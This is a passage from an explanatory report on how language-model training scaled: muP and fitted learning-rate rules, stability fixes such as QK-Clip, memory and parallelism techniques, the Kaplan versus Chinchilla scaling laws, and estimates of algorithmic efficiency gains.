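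| Change to the recipe | Loss at the copied rate | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights in the normalization layers | 2.605 | 2.553 |
| Standard attention divisor, √d | 2.555 | 2.525 |
| Default form of weight decay | 2.535 | 2.502 |
| Lion, a different optimiser | 2.519 | 2.511 |

In the last three cases, the best learning rate at width 512 was also the best at width 2,048, so a somewhat wider proxy would have avoided the problem. The failure with trainable normalization weights is more serious, because the best rate was still shifting between the two larger models. In theory, the choice of attention scaling should not have affected transfer, because Lingle kept the head size d at 128 throughout, so √d and d differed only by a constant factor. Transfer worked again when he used 32-bit arithmetic and averaged the small model's results over three random seeds, which suggests that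 low precision was part of the cause.

### Weight decay and the embedding layer

Later researchers accept that transfer often works but doubt the explanation muP's inventors gave. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the transfer to weight decay.

In its most common form, AdamW shrinks every weight at each step by the fraction η × λ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of weight decay. When muP divides η by m for a network m times as wide, it also divides this fraction by m. Developers can prevent this by multiplying λ by m, which keeps η × λ constant. This is called independent weight decay.

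The choice matters because, later in training, shrinkage from weight decay balances growth from the updates. Each update then changes a weight matrix by a fraction proportional to √(η × λ). muP's theory requires these relative updates to be four times smaller in a network 16 times as wide. The default form of weight decay shrinks them by that amount, but independent weight decay leaves them unchanged.

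Yet when Kosson and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, independent weight decay gave good transfer and the default form did not. muP assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs more closely than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of width. In their measurements, this factor soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks needed relative updates of the same size, which independent weight decay produced. muP's lower learning rate mattered mainly at the start, where it acted like a longer warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually). A stronger warmup reproduced most of the benefit.

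Weight decay is probably not the whole explanation. Kalra and Barkeshli, who traced most of muP's advantage to its faster embedding learning rate, found that stable schemes transferred well without any weight decay and that weight decay alone could not rescue an unstable one. They judged transfer by three measures:

- how closely a simple formula predicts the loss from the width and the learning rate
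- whether a given error in the learning rate costs more or less as the width grows
- how much loss a scheme gives up at very large widths compared with the best scheme

On the second and third measures, the standard parametrization with a learning rate that falls as 1/n did almost as well as muP. On the first, its prediction error was about three times larger than muP's because unstable runs made its loss curves jagged. Its best learning rate does settle as the network widens, but the noise makes that rate hard to find on small models.

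These results came from runs of a fixed length. When Kalra and Barkeshli instead trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, which is closer to how developers train language models, most schemes reached nearly the same loss at large widths. In these runs, weight decay made wide models more sensitive to learning rate errors, and they don't yet know how to scale it in this setting. Their largest models had about 1 billion parameters, and they used one random seed per configuration.

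*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) reports that, in models trained on limited data, the best weight decay followed muP's rule from a 150-million-parameter reference model up to 1.43 billion parameters. At 380 and 600 million parameters, the transferred settings were so close to the best that retuning would have gained almost nothing.

Transfer is less reliable when something other than width changes. In image models, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that muP's settings carried over to a wider network but not to a much deeper one, which learned its training data poorly, apparently because the steps were too large. The settings also came from a different dataset, and muP's inventors had warned that transfer between datasets might not work. Kalra and Barkeshli report another failure in *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent*. In double descent, a model's test error rises and then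 falls again as the model grows past the size at which it can fit all its training data. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2026) have proposed rules that cover all of those dimensions at once.

### Fitting a formula to the best learning rate

The main alternative to muP keeps the standard parametrization and a single global learning rate. The developer finds the best rate for several small models, fits a formula to the results, and uses the formula to predict the best rate for the large one. Lingle cites the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which proposed such formulas for learning rate and batch size, each as a function of training compute.

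Researchers in Shanghai describe such a procedure in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, published in January 2026. They trained models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 120 billion tokens, choosing from seven learning rates. For each size and amount of data, they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point as the best rate. To avoid training every model for longer, they used a power law to project the losses to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to all the best rates, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

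best learning rate = 38.4588 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the best learning rate by 10^(−0.2219), or 0.60, and increasing the data tenfold multiplies it by 10^(−0.3509), or 0.45. If 0.001 is best for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the formula gives 0.001 × 0.60 × 0.45, or about 0.00027, for 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

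The formula's constant is probably meant for N and D in units other than plain counts. With plain counts, the formula gives a rate of 0.00005 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens, which is below the lowest rate the researchers tried (0.00008). The choice of units doesn't affect ratios like those in the example.

The same researchers then compared the fitted formula with muP on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For muP, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter proxy and added published rules for depth, weight decay and training length. They used each method to set the learning rate for a 4-billion-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter model, each trained on 500 billion tokens.

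The fitted formula beat muP at both sizes. After a final phase with a falling learning rate, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.51% with the formula and 42.23% with muP on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.81% and 40.58%. The gaps are modest for tests where guessing scores 25%. But the 4-billion-parameter model differed from the proxy only in width, the dimension for which Yang and Hu designed muP. The researchers also had to extrapolate from 200 billion training tokens to 500 billion, though.

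The researchers suggest that newer network designs have removed part of the problem muP was meant to solve. Their models use QK-Norm, which rescales the query and key vectors before the network multiplies them together. Under the standard parametrization, attention scores did not blow up as width increased with QK-Norm, but they did when the researchers left it out of the calculation. Using separate learning rates for the embeddings, the output layer and other parts brought no real gain over one global rate.

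That last result seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's emphasis on the embedding layer. The results may differ because the global learning rate fell faster with width in their work. Kalra and Barkeshli lowered it in inverse proportion to width, so a network four times as wide got a quarter of the rate. The Shanghai models kept the same ratio of width to depth, so their parameter count grew roughly with the cube of width. Under the fitted formula, a network four times as wide would keep about 40% of the rate for the same data, so learning in its embeddings would slow down less.

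### Combining the two methods

In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean company Kakao used both methods in one large run, with muP to carry the learning rate across width and a fitted line to carry it across training length. They first checked muP on mixture-of-experts models from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion parameters. The same learning rate was best at every size under muP, while the best rate shifted under the standard parametrization. These runs were very short, at 1.3 billion tokens each, but in a longer test two models of different widths still shared a best rate after 100 billion tokens.

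The final model had 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active per token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. To choose its learning rate, the team trained a proxy model a quarter as wide at five rates for about 500 billion tokens. The best rate fell as training went on, and extending a line through the later part of this decline to 10 trillion tokens gave a rate of 0.000385.

Kim and colleagues put the compute for the final run at about 98 times that of the proxy runs combined. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives a lower figure:

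- five proxy runs: 5 × 6 × 3.3 billion × 500 billion, or about 5 × 10²² FLOPs
- final run: 6 × 17 billion × 10 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

By this count, the final run used about 20 times the compute of the five proxy runs combined, and about 100 times that of a single one. The search therefore probably used about 5% as much compute as the final run, rather than 1%, which is still a small share. A joint fit over size and data would have required repeating the search at two larger widths, raising its compute to almost five times as much.

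The final run had no loss spikes, and the model beat two of the comparable open models on a harder version of MMLU with similar or less training compute. This shows that the learning rate worked, but a different rate might have worked better, and the team says it was not feasible to check this at full scale. The team also extrapolated far beyond its data, extending a line that covered only 255 to 502 billion tokens to a run 20 times longer.

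Batch size is less settled than learning rate. Kim and colleagues report that earlier studies disagree about whether the best batch size depends on total compute or only on the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues chose their own batch size to keep the hardware busy.

### Who has used muP

Evidence that developers have used hyperparameter transfer ranges from a developer's own account, such as Kakao's description of its run, to a single citation. Kosson et al. and Lingle have collected much of this evidence.

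| Model or developer | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | Used muP for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, but not for its largest, with 13 billion |
| MiniCPM, LLM360, and models from the Falcon team and Cohere | Kosson and colleagues list them as users of muP variants |
| Kakao's 155-billion-parameter model | Kakao reports using muP together with a fitted rule for training length |
| Llama 4 | Meta used an internal technique called MetaP, which Kosson and colleagues consider likely to be similar |
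| Grok-2 | Its configuration files suggest muP |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's report cites a muP paper |

The evidence is weakest for GPT-4. According to Kosson and colleagues, the GPT-4 report cites a muP paper co-written by OpenAI staff, but they count GPT-4 among the models whose training details are unknown. OpenAI knew of the method, since the 2022 muP experiments included a version of GPT-3. But the citation doesn't show that OpenAI used muP to train GPT-4, and no public evidence supports claims that GPT-4 depended on it.

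### What a bad learning rate costs

Lingle's results give a rough estimate of how much compute a poor learning rate wastes. Under muP, his best loss fell from 2.953 at 75 million parameters to 2.511 at 1.2 billion, an improvement that took about 16 times as much compute. With a learning rate four times too low, the larger model reached only 2.553, losing about a tenth of that improvement. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of compute, the badly tuned run used about 1.3 times (16^0.10) as much compute as a well-tuned run would need to reach the same loss.

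The same calculation gives the other factors below. For the 10-billion-parameter model, it uses the improvement from 600 million to 10 billion parameters.

| Model | Learning rate | Loss | Compute wasted, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion, muP | best | 2.511 | 1 |
| | 4 times too low | 2.553 | 1.3 |
| | 4 times too high | 2.563 | 1.4 |
| | 16 times too low | 2.711 | 3.7 |
| | 16 times too high | 3.244 | more than 16 |
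| 1.2 billion, standard | best | 2.574 | 1 |
| | 2 times too high | 2.605 | 1.3 |
| | 4 times too high | 2.738 | 3.4 |
| | 64 times too high (best for the smallest model) | 7.247 | training failed |
| 10 billion, muP | best | 2.161 | 1 |
| | 2 times too low | 2.167 | 1.06 |
| | 8 times too low | 2.238 | 2.1 |

These factors assume that loss follows a straight line on logarithmic scales between two model sizes, and each rests on a single run. They are probably slightly too low, because the real curve flattens towards the larger model. Even so, small errors in the learning rate do little harm under muP, and setting it too high does much more harm under the standard parametrization.

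The standard parametrization also made the best learning rate harder to predict. Lingle's best rate halved between widths 128 and 512 but fell 32-fold between 512 and 2,048. A team that had seen only the first drop and expected another halving would have ended with a loss of 2.902 instead of 2.574. A fitted formula is reliable only if the best rate changes regularly, and it changed far more regularly in the Shanghai models, which used QK-Norm and weight decay, than in Lingle's.

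Even with the best learning rate for each, the standard network had a higher loss than the muP network (2.574 versus 2.511). That corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5 for muP, but part of the gain comes from other changes, since the standard network also had biases and trainable normalization weights. For the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the difference between losses of 2.03 and 1.98 corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in compute, based on the power law from the original GPT-3 paper. This factor includes the effects of the mismatched position encoding and precision.

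### Was muP necessary?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 before Yang and Hu published muP in 2021, so large language models didn't need muP to get started. They don't seem to need it now either, since later researchers have found several substitutes, including fitted formulas, a faster learning rate for the embeddings alone, and a longer warmup with independent weight decay. In the one direct comparison at 12 billion parameters, the fitted formula did better.

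The evidence better supports the claim that large runs needed some way to predict their settings. Copying a small model's settings unchanged made training diverge in the translation and BERT experiments and ruined Lingle's 1.2-billion-parameter model, failures that more compute would not have fixed.

But a team with no way to predict hyperparameters could still have searched for them at full size. In Lingle's tests, the standard parametrization had a workable learning rate at every width, and a team could find it by trying five rates on the large model. This would take at most five times the compute of a single run, and less if the team stopped the bad runs early. Searching several settings together would take more. By this reckoning, predicting the learning rate saved compute, perhaps by a factor of a few, but did not make otherwise impossible runs possible. That saving is small compared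 with the growth in compute across the GPT-3 family, which was about 1,400-fold.

OpenAI adjusted GPT-3's learning rate crudely but in the right direction. From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, width grew 16-fold and the learning rate fell tenfold. If Lingle had applied the same ratio to his standard networks, which also span a 16-fold range of widths, the widest would have ended with a loss of about 2.74. That is much worse than the best result, equivalent to wasting about two-thirds of the compute, but far better than the 7.247 that came from leaving the rate unchanged. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI also increased the batch size, which usually allows a higher learning rate. Still, it suggests that a competent team could have worked out GPT-3's learning rates from small experiments, even if muP or a careful fit would have used the compute more efficiently.

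## What else had to change before more compute could be used?

Even with a good learning rate, developers couldn't put more compute into one training run until they could train deeper networks, fit larger models in the chips' memory, and keep most of the chips busy. They also had to decide how to divide the compute between a larger model and more text, and for about two years many followed a rule that put too much into the model.

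### Keeping deep networks stable

During training, the gradient reaches the first layer by passing back through all the later ones, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. If each of GPT-3's 96 layers shrank the gradient by 10%, only 0.004% of it would reach the first layer, and if each enlarged it by 10%, it would arrive about 9,400 times larger. In a plain stack of layers, such shrinkage or growth makes the early layers very hard to train, however much compute the developer uses.

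Residual connections, which researchers introduced for image networks in 2015, avoid this. They are the additions to the running state whose size CompleteP adjusts, and they give the gradient a direct path back through the network. Normalisation can interfere with that path, depending on where it is placed. The original Transformer normalised the running state after every addition, which put a rescaling step on the path at each block. GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead normalise the input to each block, without rescaling the running state.

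Developers could also train models with the normalization in its original position if they warmed up the learning rate carefully, so warmup was a partial substitute for moving it. Large language models have no comparable substitute for residual connections.

Fixes like these can look unimportant when researchers measure them by the compute they save, because a network that already trains stably has little to gain from a stability fix. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) summarises results from Gundlach and colleagues in which five changes, including a newer form of normalization at the block's input, together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 1.5.

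Attention can also become unstable. The network exponentiates attention scores to set how much weight each token gets, so a token whose score is 10 points higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. If scores grow into the hundreds, nearly all the weight can fall on one token, and a small change in the network may move it to a different one. The Shanghai researchers used QK-Norm, which is one way to limit the scores.

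The Chinese company Moonshot AI needed another solution for Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. In *Kimi K2*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe training it with Muon, a newer optimiser. Unlike Adam, Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole and orthogonalises its update, so that the change is about equally strong in every direction. In the team's earlier experiments, models trained with Muon learned substantially more from the same data and compute than models trained with AdamW. But when the team tried plain Muon on a model with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000. They write that scores that high usually lead to loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) and occasionally to divergence.

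QK-Norm didn't suit the model's attention design, which never constructs the full keys when the model is in use. Capping the scores directly didn't solve the problem either, because the query-key products could keep growing before the cap was applied. The team therefore added a step called QK-Clip after each update. It finds the largest score S that each attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer) produced on the current batch. If S is above 100, QK-Clip shrinks that head's query and key weights enough to bring the score down to 100. In the simplest case, it multiplies both sets of weights by √(100/S). If S is 400, for example, it halves both sets, which would reduce the score to a quarter of its size.

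During the full run, the largest scores soon reached the limit of 100 and fell below it only after about 30% of the training steps. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and *Kimi K2* shows the unsmoothed loss curve. By the usual estimate, the run took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly ten times as much as GPT-3.

The team did not train the full model without QK-Clip, so it is uncertain whether the run would have failed. Large scores are not always harmful. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) describes further training of a finished 7-billion-parameter model whose largest score was already about 4,800. The scores hardly grew under Muon, and the model did not need QK-Clip. Pretraining from random weights is a harder test, though. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another large model, whose developers adopted QK-Clip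 after they saw scores grow under Muon.

Moonshot could also have used AdamW, which produced exploding scores less often in its experiments but would probably have needed more data or compute to reach the same loss. QK-Clip therefore made Muon usable at this scale, but a trillion-parameter run did not require it.

### Fitting long texts into memory

The table of attention scores has an entry for each pair of tokens, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. For 2,048 tokens, the context length of GPT-3, a full square table for one head in one layer has 4.2 million entries and takes 8.4 megabytes in 16-bit numbers. For 131,072 tokens, it takes 34 gigabytes.

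FlashAttention avoids storing the table. It loads small blocks of queries and keys into the chip's fastest memory, computes their scores, adds the results to running totals and discards the scores. The output is the same, apart from rounding. This saves time mainly because the chip moves less data in and out of its slower memory. Byrnes cites a threefold speed-up for some training setups and less for others. This gain doesn't appear in a count of FLOPs, since the chip does at least as much arithmetic.

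A different memory problem arises when a trained model writes text. The model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and for every token, each head stores a key of 128 numbers and a value of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, each token adds 4.7 megabytes to the cache. The table shows how large the cache would be if a model of this shape handled 131,072 tokens.

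| Attention design | Keys and values stored per layer | Cache for one text |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head (the original) | one set for each of 96 heads | 618 gigabytes |
| Grouped-query, with 8 groups | one set for every 12 heads | 52 gigabytes |
| Multi-query | one set shared by all heads | 6.4 gigabytes |

Multi-query attention, from 2019, made long contexts practical, but models using it performed worse than those with the original design. According to Byrnes, grouped-query and latent attention later recovered most of the lost quality. Latent attention stores one short compressed vector per token, from which every head derives its own keys and values. Byrnes considers such methods very important but has found no good estimate of their value in compute.

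They affect pretraining less directly, because the model then reads all the tokens of a text in parallel and doesn't need this cache. They matter more for long conversations and for reinforcement learning, where the model has to write out its attempts.

None of these designs was indispensable, since developers keep finding others. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 only 64 attention heads per layer, half as many as the otherwise similar DeepSeek-V3. With 128 heads, K2 would have needed 83% more compute to process a text of 128,000 tokens. The team's smaller experiments suggested that doubling the heads lowers the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. K2's successor, Kimi K3, relies less on ordinary attention. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it has 69 layers of linear attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size however long the text is, and 24 layers of latent attention.

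### Spreading one run over thousands of chips

DeepMind used 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs to train its Gopher model, which would take one chip about 46 years at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. One chip also could not hold the largest models. Kimi K2's parameters take up 2.1 terabytes at two bytes each, and training needs more space for gradients and the optimiser's records. Developers therefore needed a way to divide a run between chips, and there are several.

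In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model, process different parts of each batch and combine their gradients. This works only as long as the batch is large enough to divide. Tensor parallelism divides the individual weight matrices, so chips have to exchange results within every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a different set of layers. The later chips then wait for the first results to arrive, and the earlier ones wait for gradients to come back. With p stages and a batch cut into m parts, the idle share in a simple pipeline is:

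idle share = (p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

Moonshot used a pipeline with 16 stages. In a simple pipeline of that length, the chips would be idle 48% of the time if each batch were split into 16 parts, and 19% if it were split into 64. The team reduced the idle time further by overlapping computation with communication. Its setup could run on any multiple of 32 machines with eight chips each, so the team could change the cluster's size without redesigning the run.

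Changing the optimiser can disrupt these arrangements. Adam updates every weight separately, so developers can divide a matrix between chips at any point. Muon, however, needs the whole matrix to orthogonalise the update. In *Motif 3*, the developers kept each expert's matrices together so that the chips could update the experts without communicating. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a training library that now divides Muon's records between chips and supports the clipped version of Muon for trillion-parameter models. A laboratory without such software might have found Muon too slow to use, even if Muon needed fewer training steps.

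Mixture-of-experts models also need load balancing. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and sends each token to eight of them. Suppose 16 chips hold 24 experts each and one chip receives twice the average number of tokens. The other 15 have to wait for it, and the layer takes about twice as long. The imbalance can also grow during training, because experts that receive more tokens early on learn faster and then receive still more, while others barely train.

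Developers counter this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the loss, limiting how many tokens an expert accepts, or adjusting the scores that assign tokens to experts. The problem isn't fully solved, as *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) shows. These models need some form of balancing, but large runs don't require experts. GPT-3 and Gopher were dense, so every token used all the parameters. Experts save compute, by a factor of 1.69 in *Kimi K2*'s comparison of its sparsest practical design with one that had a sixth as many experts.

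### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The usual estimate of training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of tokens. The best combination of the two is the one that minimises the loss.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. It found that the best model size grows like C^0.73 and the amount of data like C^0.27, where C is compute. Ten times as much compute therefore calls for a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. The paper influenced the size of GPT-3, and for the next two years many developers built larger models without giving them more data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters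 and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had 530 billion, but both trained on 300 billion tokens or fewer.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, challenged this rule at DeepMind with more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best allocation in three ways:

- For each amount of compute, they found the model with the lowest loss among all their training curves. The best size grew like C^0.50.
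- They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of several sizes on each, and located the bottom of each curve of loss against size. This gave C^0.49.
- They fitted one formula for the loss to all the results. This gave C^0.46.

On these estimates, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times as much compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. This result led to the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

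The two prescriptions give very different model sizes for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 120N². The best model size is then √(5.76 × 10²³/120), or 69 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, N = 1.3 billion × C^0.73, C is in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Gopher's budget is 6,667 of these units, so the formula gives 804 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for only 119 billion tokens.

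| Allocation | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' formula | 804 billion | 119 billion | 0.15 |
| Same formula, adjusted for batch size | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.4 |
| Gopher, as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The second row is the fairer version of Kaplan's rule. The basic formula assumes very small batches, which use the least compute but make training slow. The larger batches that Kaplan and colleagues recommend as a compromise need about twice as much compute for the same result.

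DeepMind tested its prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and scored 65.1% against 54.4% on BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, which made it much cheaper to run. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different mix of text and a modified tokenizer. Its larger dataset may also have contained more of the test material, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge for the language modelling tests. They had only these two runs to compare at this scale.

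The third method shows why Gopher's allocation was poor. It models the loss as a fixed minimum plus one penalty for too few parameters and another for too little data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the fitted constants as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. For Gopher, the parameter penalty is 0.053 and the data penalty is 0.221, so too little data hurt it much more than too few parameters. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the parameter penalty to 0.085, but its additional text lowers the data penalty to 0.142, so the predicted loss falls from 1.967 to 1.920. A later reanalysis corrected some of these constants, which moved the third method's exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, closer to those of the other two methods.

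### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate schedule explained the gap between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues, but it turned out to explain little of it. The guess was reasonable because Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run as if it would last 131 billion tokens. The learning rate had therefore hardly fallen at the point where a shorter run would have ended, which made short runs look worse than they should have.

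In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the method one feature at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each change.

| Method | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.864 |
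| Count the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the learning rate's decline to the length of the run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Keep the learning rate constant after warmup, but tune the optimiser for each size | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Kaplan and colleagues had left the embeddings and the output layer out of their counts because this made their curves cleaner. The omission hardly matters for large models. With Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an output layer as wide as GPT-3's has 0.6 billion weights, compared with 174 billion in the rest of the network. But a small network with 4 layers and a width of 128 has 6.4 million weights in its output layer and only 0.8 million elsewhere. As models grow, the omitted share shrinks, so the counted size rises faster than the true size and the exponent comes out too high.

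The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best total training length for some of the small ones, so these models needed extra text just to finish it. This made small budgets seem to need a lot of data, and made that need seem to grow slowly as budgets increased. A fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens caused a similar problem, because a small model on a small budget got only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch size problem and corrected for it mathematically, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73.

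Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion by calculation. They used Chinchilla's formula for the loss to simulate models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had trained, left the embeddings out of the parameter count, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They attribute the discrepancy mainly to leaving out the embeddings in small-scale experiments, while Porian and colleagues also give substantial weight to the warmup and the optimiser. The two accounts are compatible because Pearce and Song were explaining the corrected exponent of 0.73, which already allowed for batch size.

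*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the difference between Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's to Kaplan's use of runs that had not converged. Porian and colleagues' last experiment counts against this, because they recovered Chinchilla's exponent from runs that stopped well short of convergence.

The error thus came partly from using one set of hyperparameters for models of very different sizes, which also causes the failures that muP addresses. It was also hard to detect with little compute, because each fault fades as models grow, while following the rule drawn from the small models wastes more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 analysis, estimates that switching rules gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1.75 for models of GPT-2's scale and 4 for models the size of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model.

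Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends could not continue indefinitely. Under their rule, data would grow too slowly to support the predicted improvement beyond about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, though they thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They speculated that Transformers might reach their best possible performance near that point. Developers, including Moonshot with Kimi K2, have since trained well past it using much more data. Developers trained GPT-3 and Gopher without a better allocation of compute between model size and data, but some correction would have become necessary as compute budgets grew.

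Many developers now depart from 20 tokens per parameter on purpose, because that ratio only minimises training loss for a given budget, and a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. Kimi K2, a mixture of experts, was trained on about 475 tokens per active parameter, or 15 per total parameter. The original rule doesn't specify which count to use for such models. Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both laws and, on one large set of results, predicts the loss of larger models with about a third of the error of Chinchilla's form.

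### Is keeping chips busy algorithmic progress?

A training run's utilization is the number of operations its chips perform as a share of their theoretical maximum. Adding chips tends to lower utilization because the chips spend more time communicating and waiting. Byrnes objects to counting the work of restoring utilization as algorithmic progress if the compute total already includes the added chips.

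His example is a laboratory with 60% utilization that buys more chips, falls to 40%, and gets back to 60% through clever programming. Suppose it goes from 10,000 chips to 20,000. It starts with the equivalent of 6,000 chips working at full speed, has 8,000 after the purchase, and has 12,000 after the programming. Its effective compute has doubled, but someone who counts a doubling from the chips and a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain from the programming will conclude that it has tripled.

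The percentages are hypothetical, so the example shows how double counting could happen but not how often it does. Byrnes suspects that double counting inflates a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, who guessed that algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of 4 per year. Amodei's estimate included ways of running models more efficiently on hardware. Over seven years, that rate would compound to a factor of about 16,000, and Byrnes thinks even 3,000 is implausible. Some readers replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model.

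He also points out that such savings are limited. A run at 40% utilization can improve by at most a factor of 2.5, because no chip can exceed 100%. He guesses that engineers working on fixed hardware might gain a factor of 20 over a careless first version and perhaps 3 over one that is several months old. New chips restore some room for improvement, but the gains don't multiply without limit from one generation to the next.

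The engineering still mattered. Without the repair, twice as many chips would have delivered only 1.33 times as much computation (8,000/6,000). The repair supplied the remaining factor of 1.5, for a total of 2. An analyst can credit the engineers with the factor of 1.5 as long as they credit the chip purchase with only 1.33.

If training compute is measured as the number of operations actually performed, it already includes the whole doubling and the extra work that FlashAttention gets out of the same chips. Estimates of algorithmic progress that use this measure should therefore exclude both gains, even though both required new methods.

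## How much compute have better algorithms and better data saved?

Researchers have measured these savings in two ways. One is to retrain old and new methods side by side and count the operations each needs to reach the same result. The other is to collect published results for many models and fit a formula that separates the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size. Retraining gives cleaner comparisons, but only for a few methods and mostly at small scale. A fitted formula can cover a whole field over a decade, but it gives a wrong answer if its assumptions about the laboratories are wrong.

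### Retraining image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown trained newer image classifiers, mostly from public code, until each one matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They counted the operations this took. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time.

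EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, from 2012. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, hardware improving at the original Moore's law rate would have become 11 times more efficient.

Even this controlled comparison depends on training details. When Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate fall smoothly instead of in steps, the measured efficiency of the newer models often rose by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The rate of improvement also varies between fields. In machine translation, the 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less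 compute to match a 2014 system.

Hernandez and Brown think the 44-fold figure may strongly underestimate progress in image recognition, because it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with earlier methods. As an example of how large such savings can be, they say that scaling up DQN, a 2013 method for learning to play video games, to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo needed. They also tried to train ShuffleNet, an efficient newer design, without batch normalization, and could not get it to learn at all. They suspect that carefully chosen initial weights would have fixed this, but that more compute would not have.

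They also estimated the combined effect of better algorithms and more compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and, by their measure, algorithms became 25 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about a fifth of that increase.

### Fitting a formula to published results

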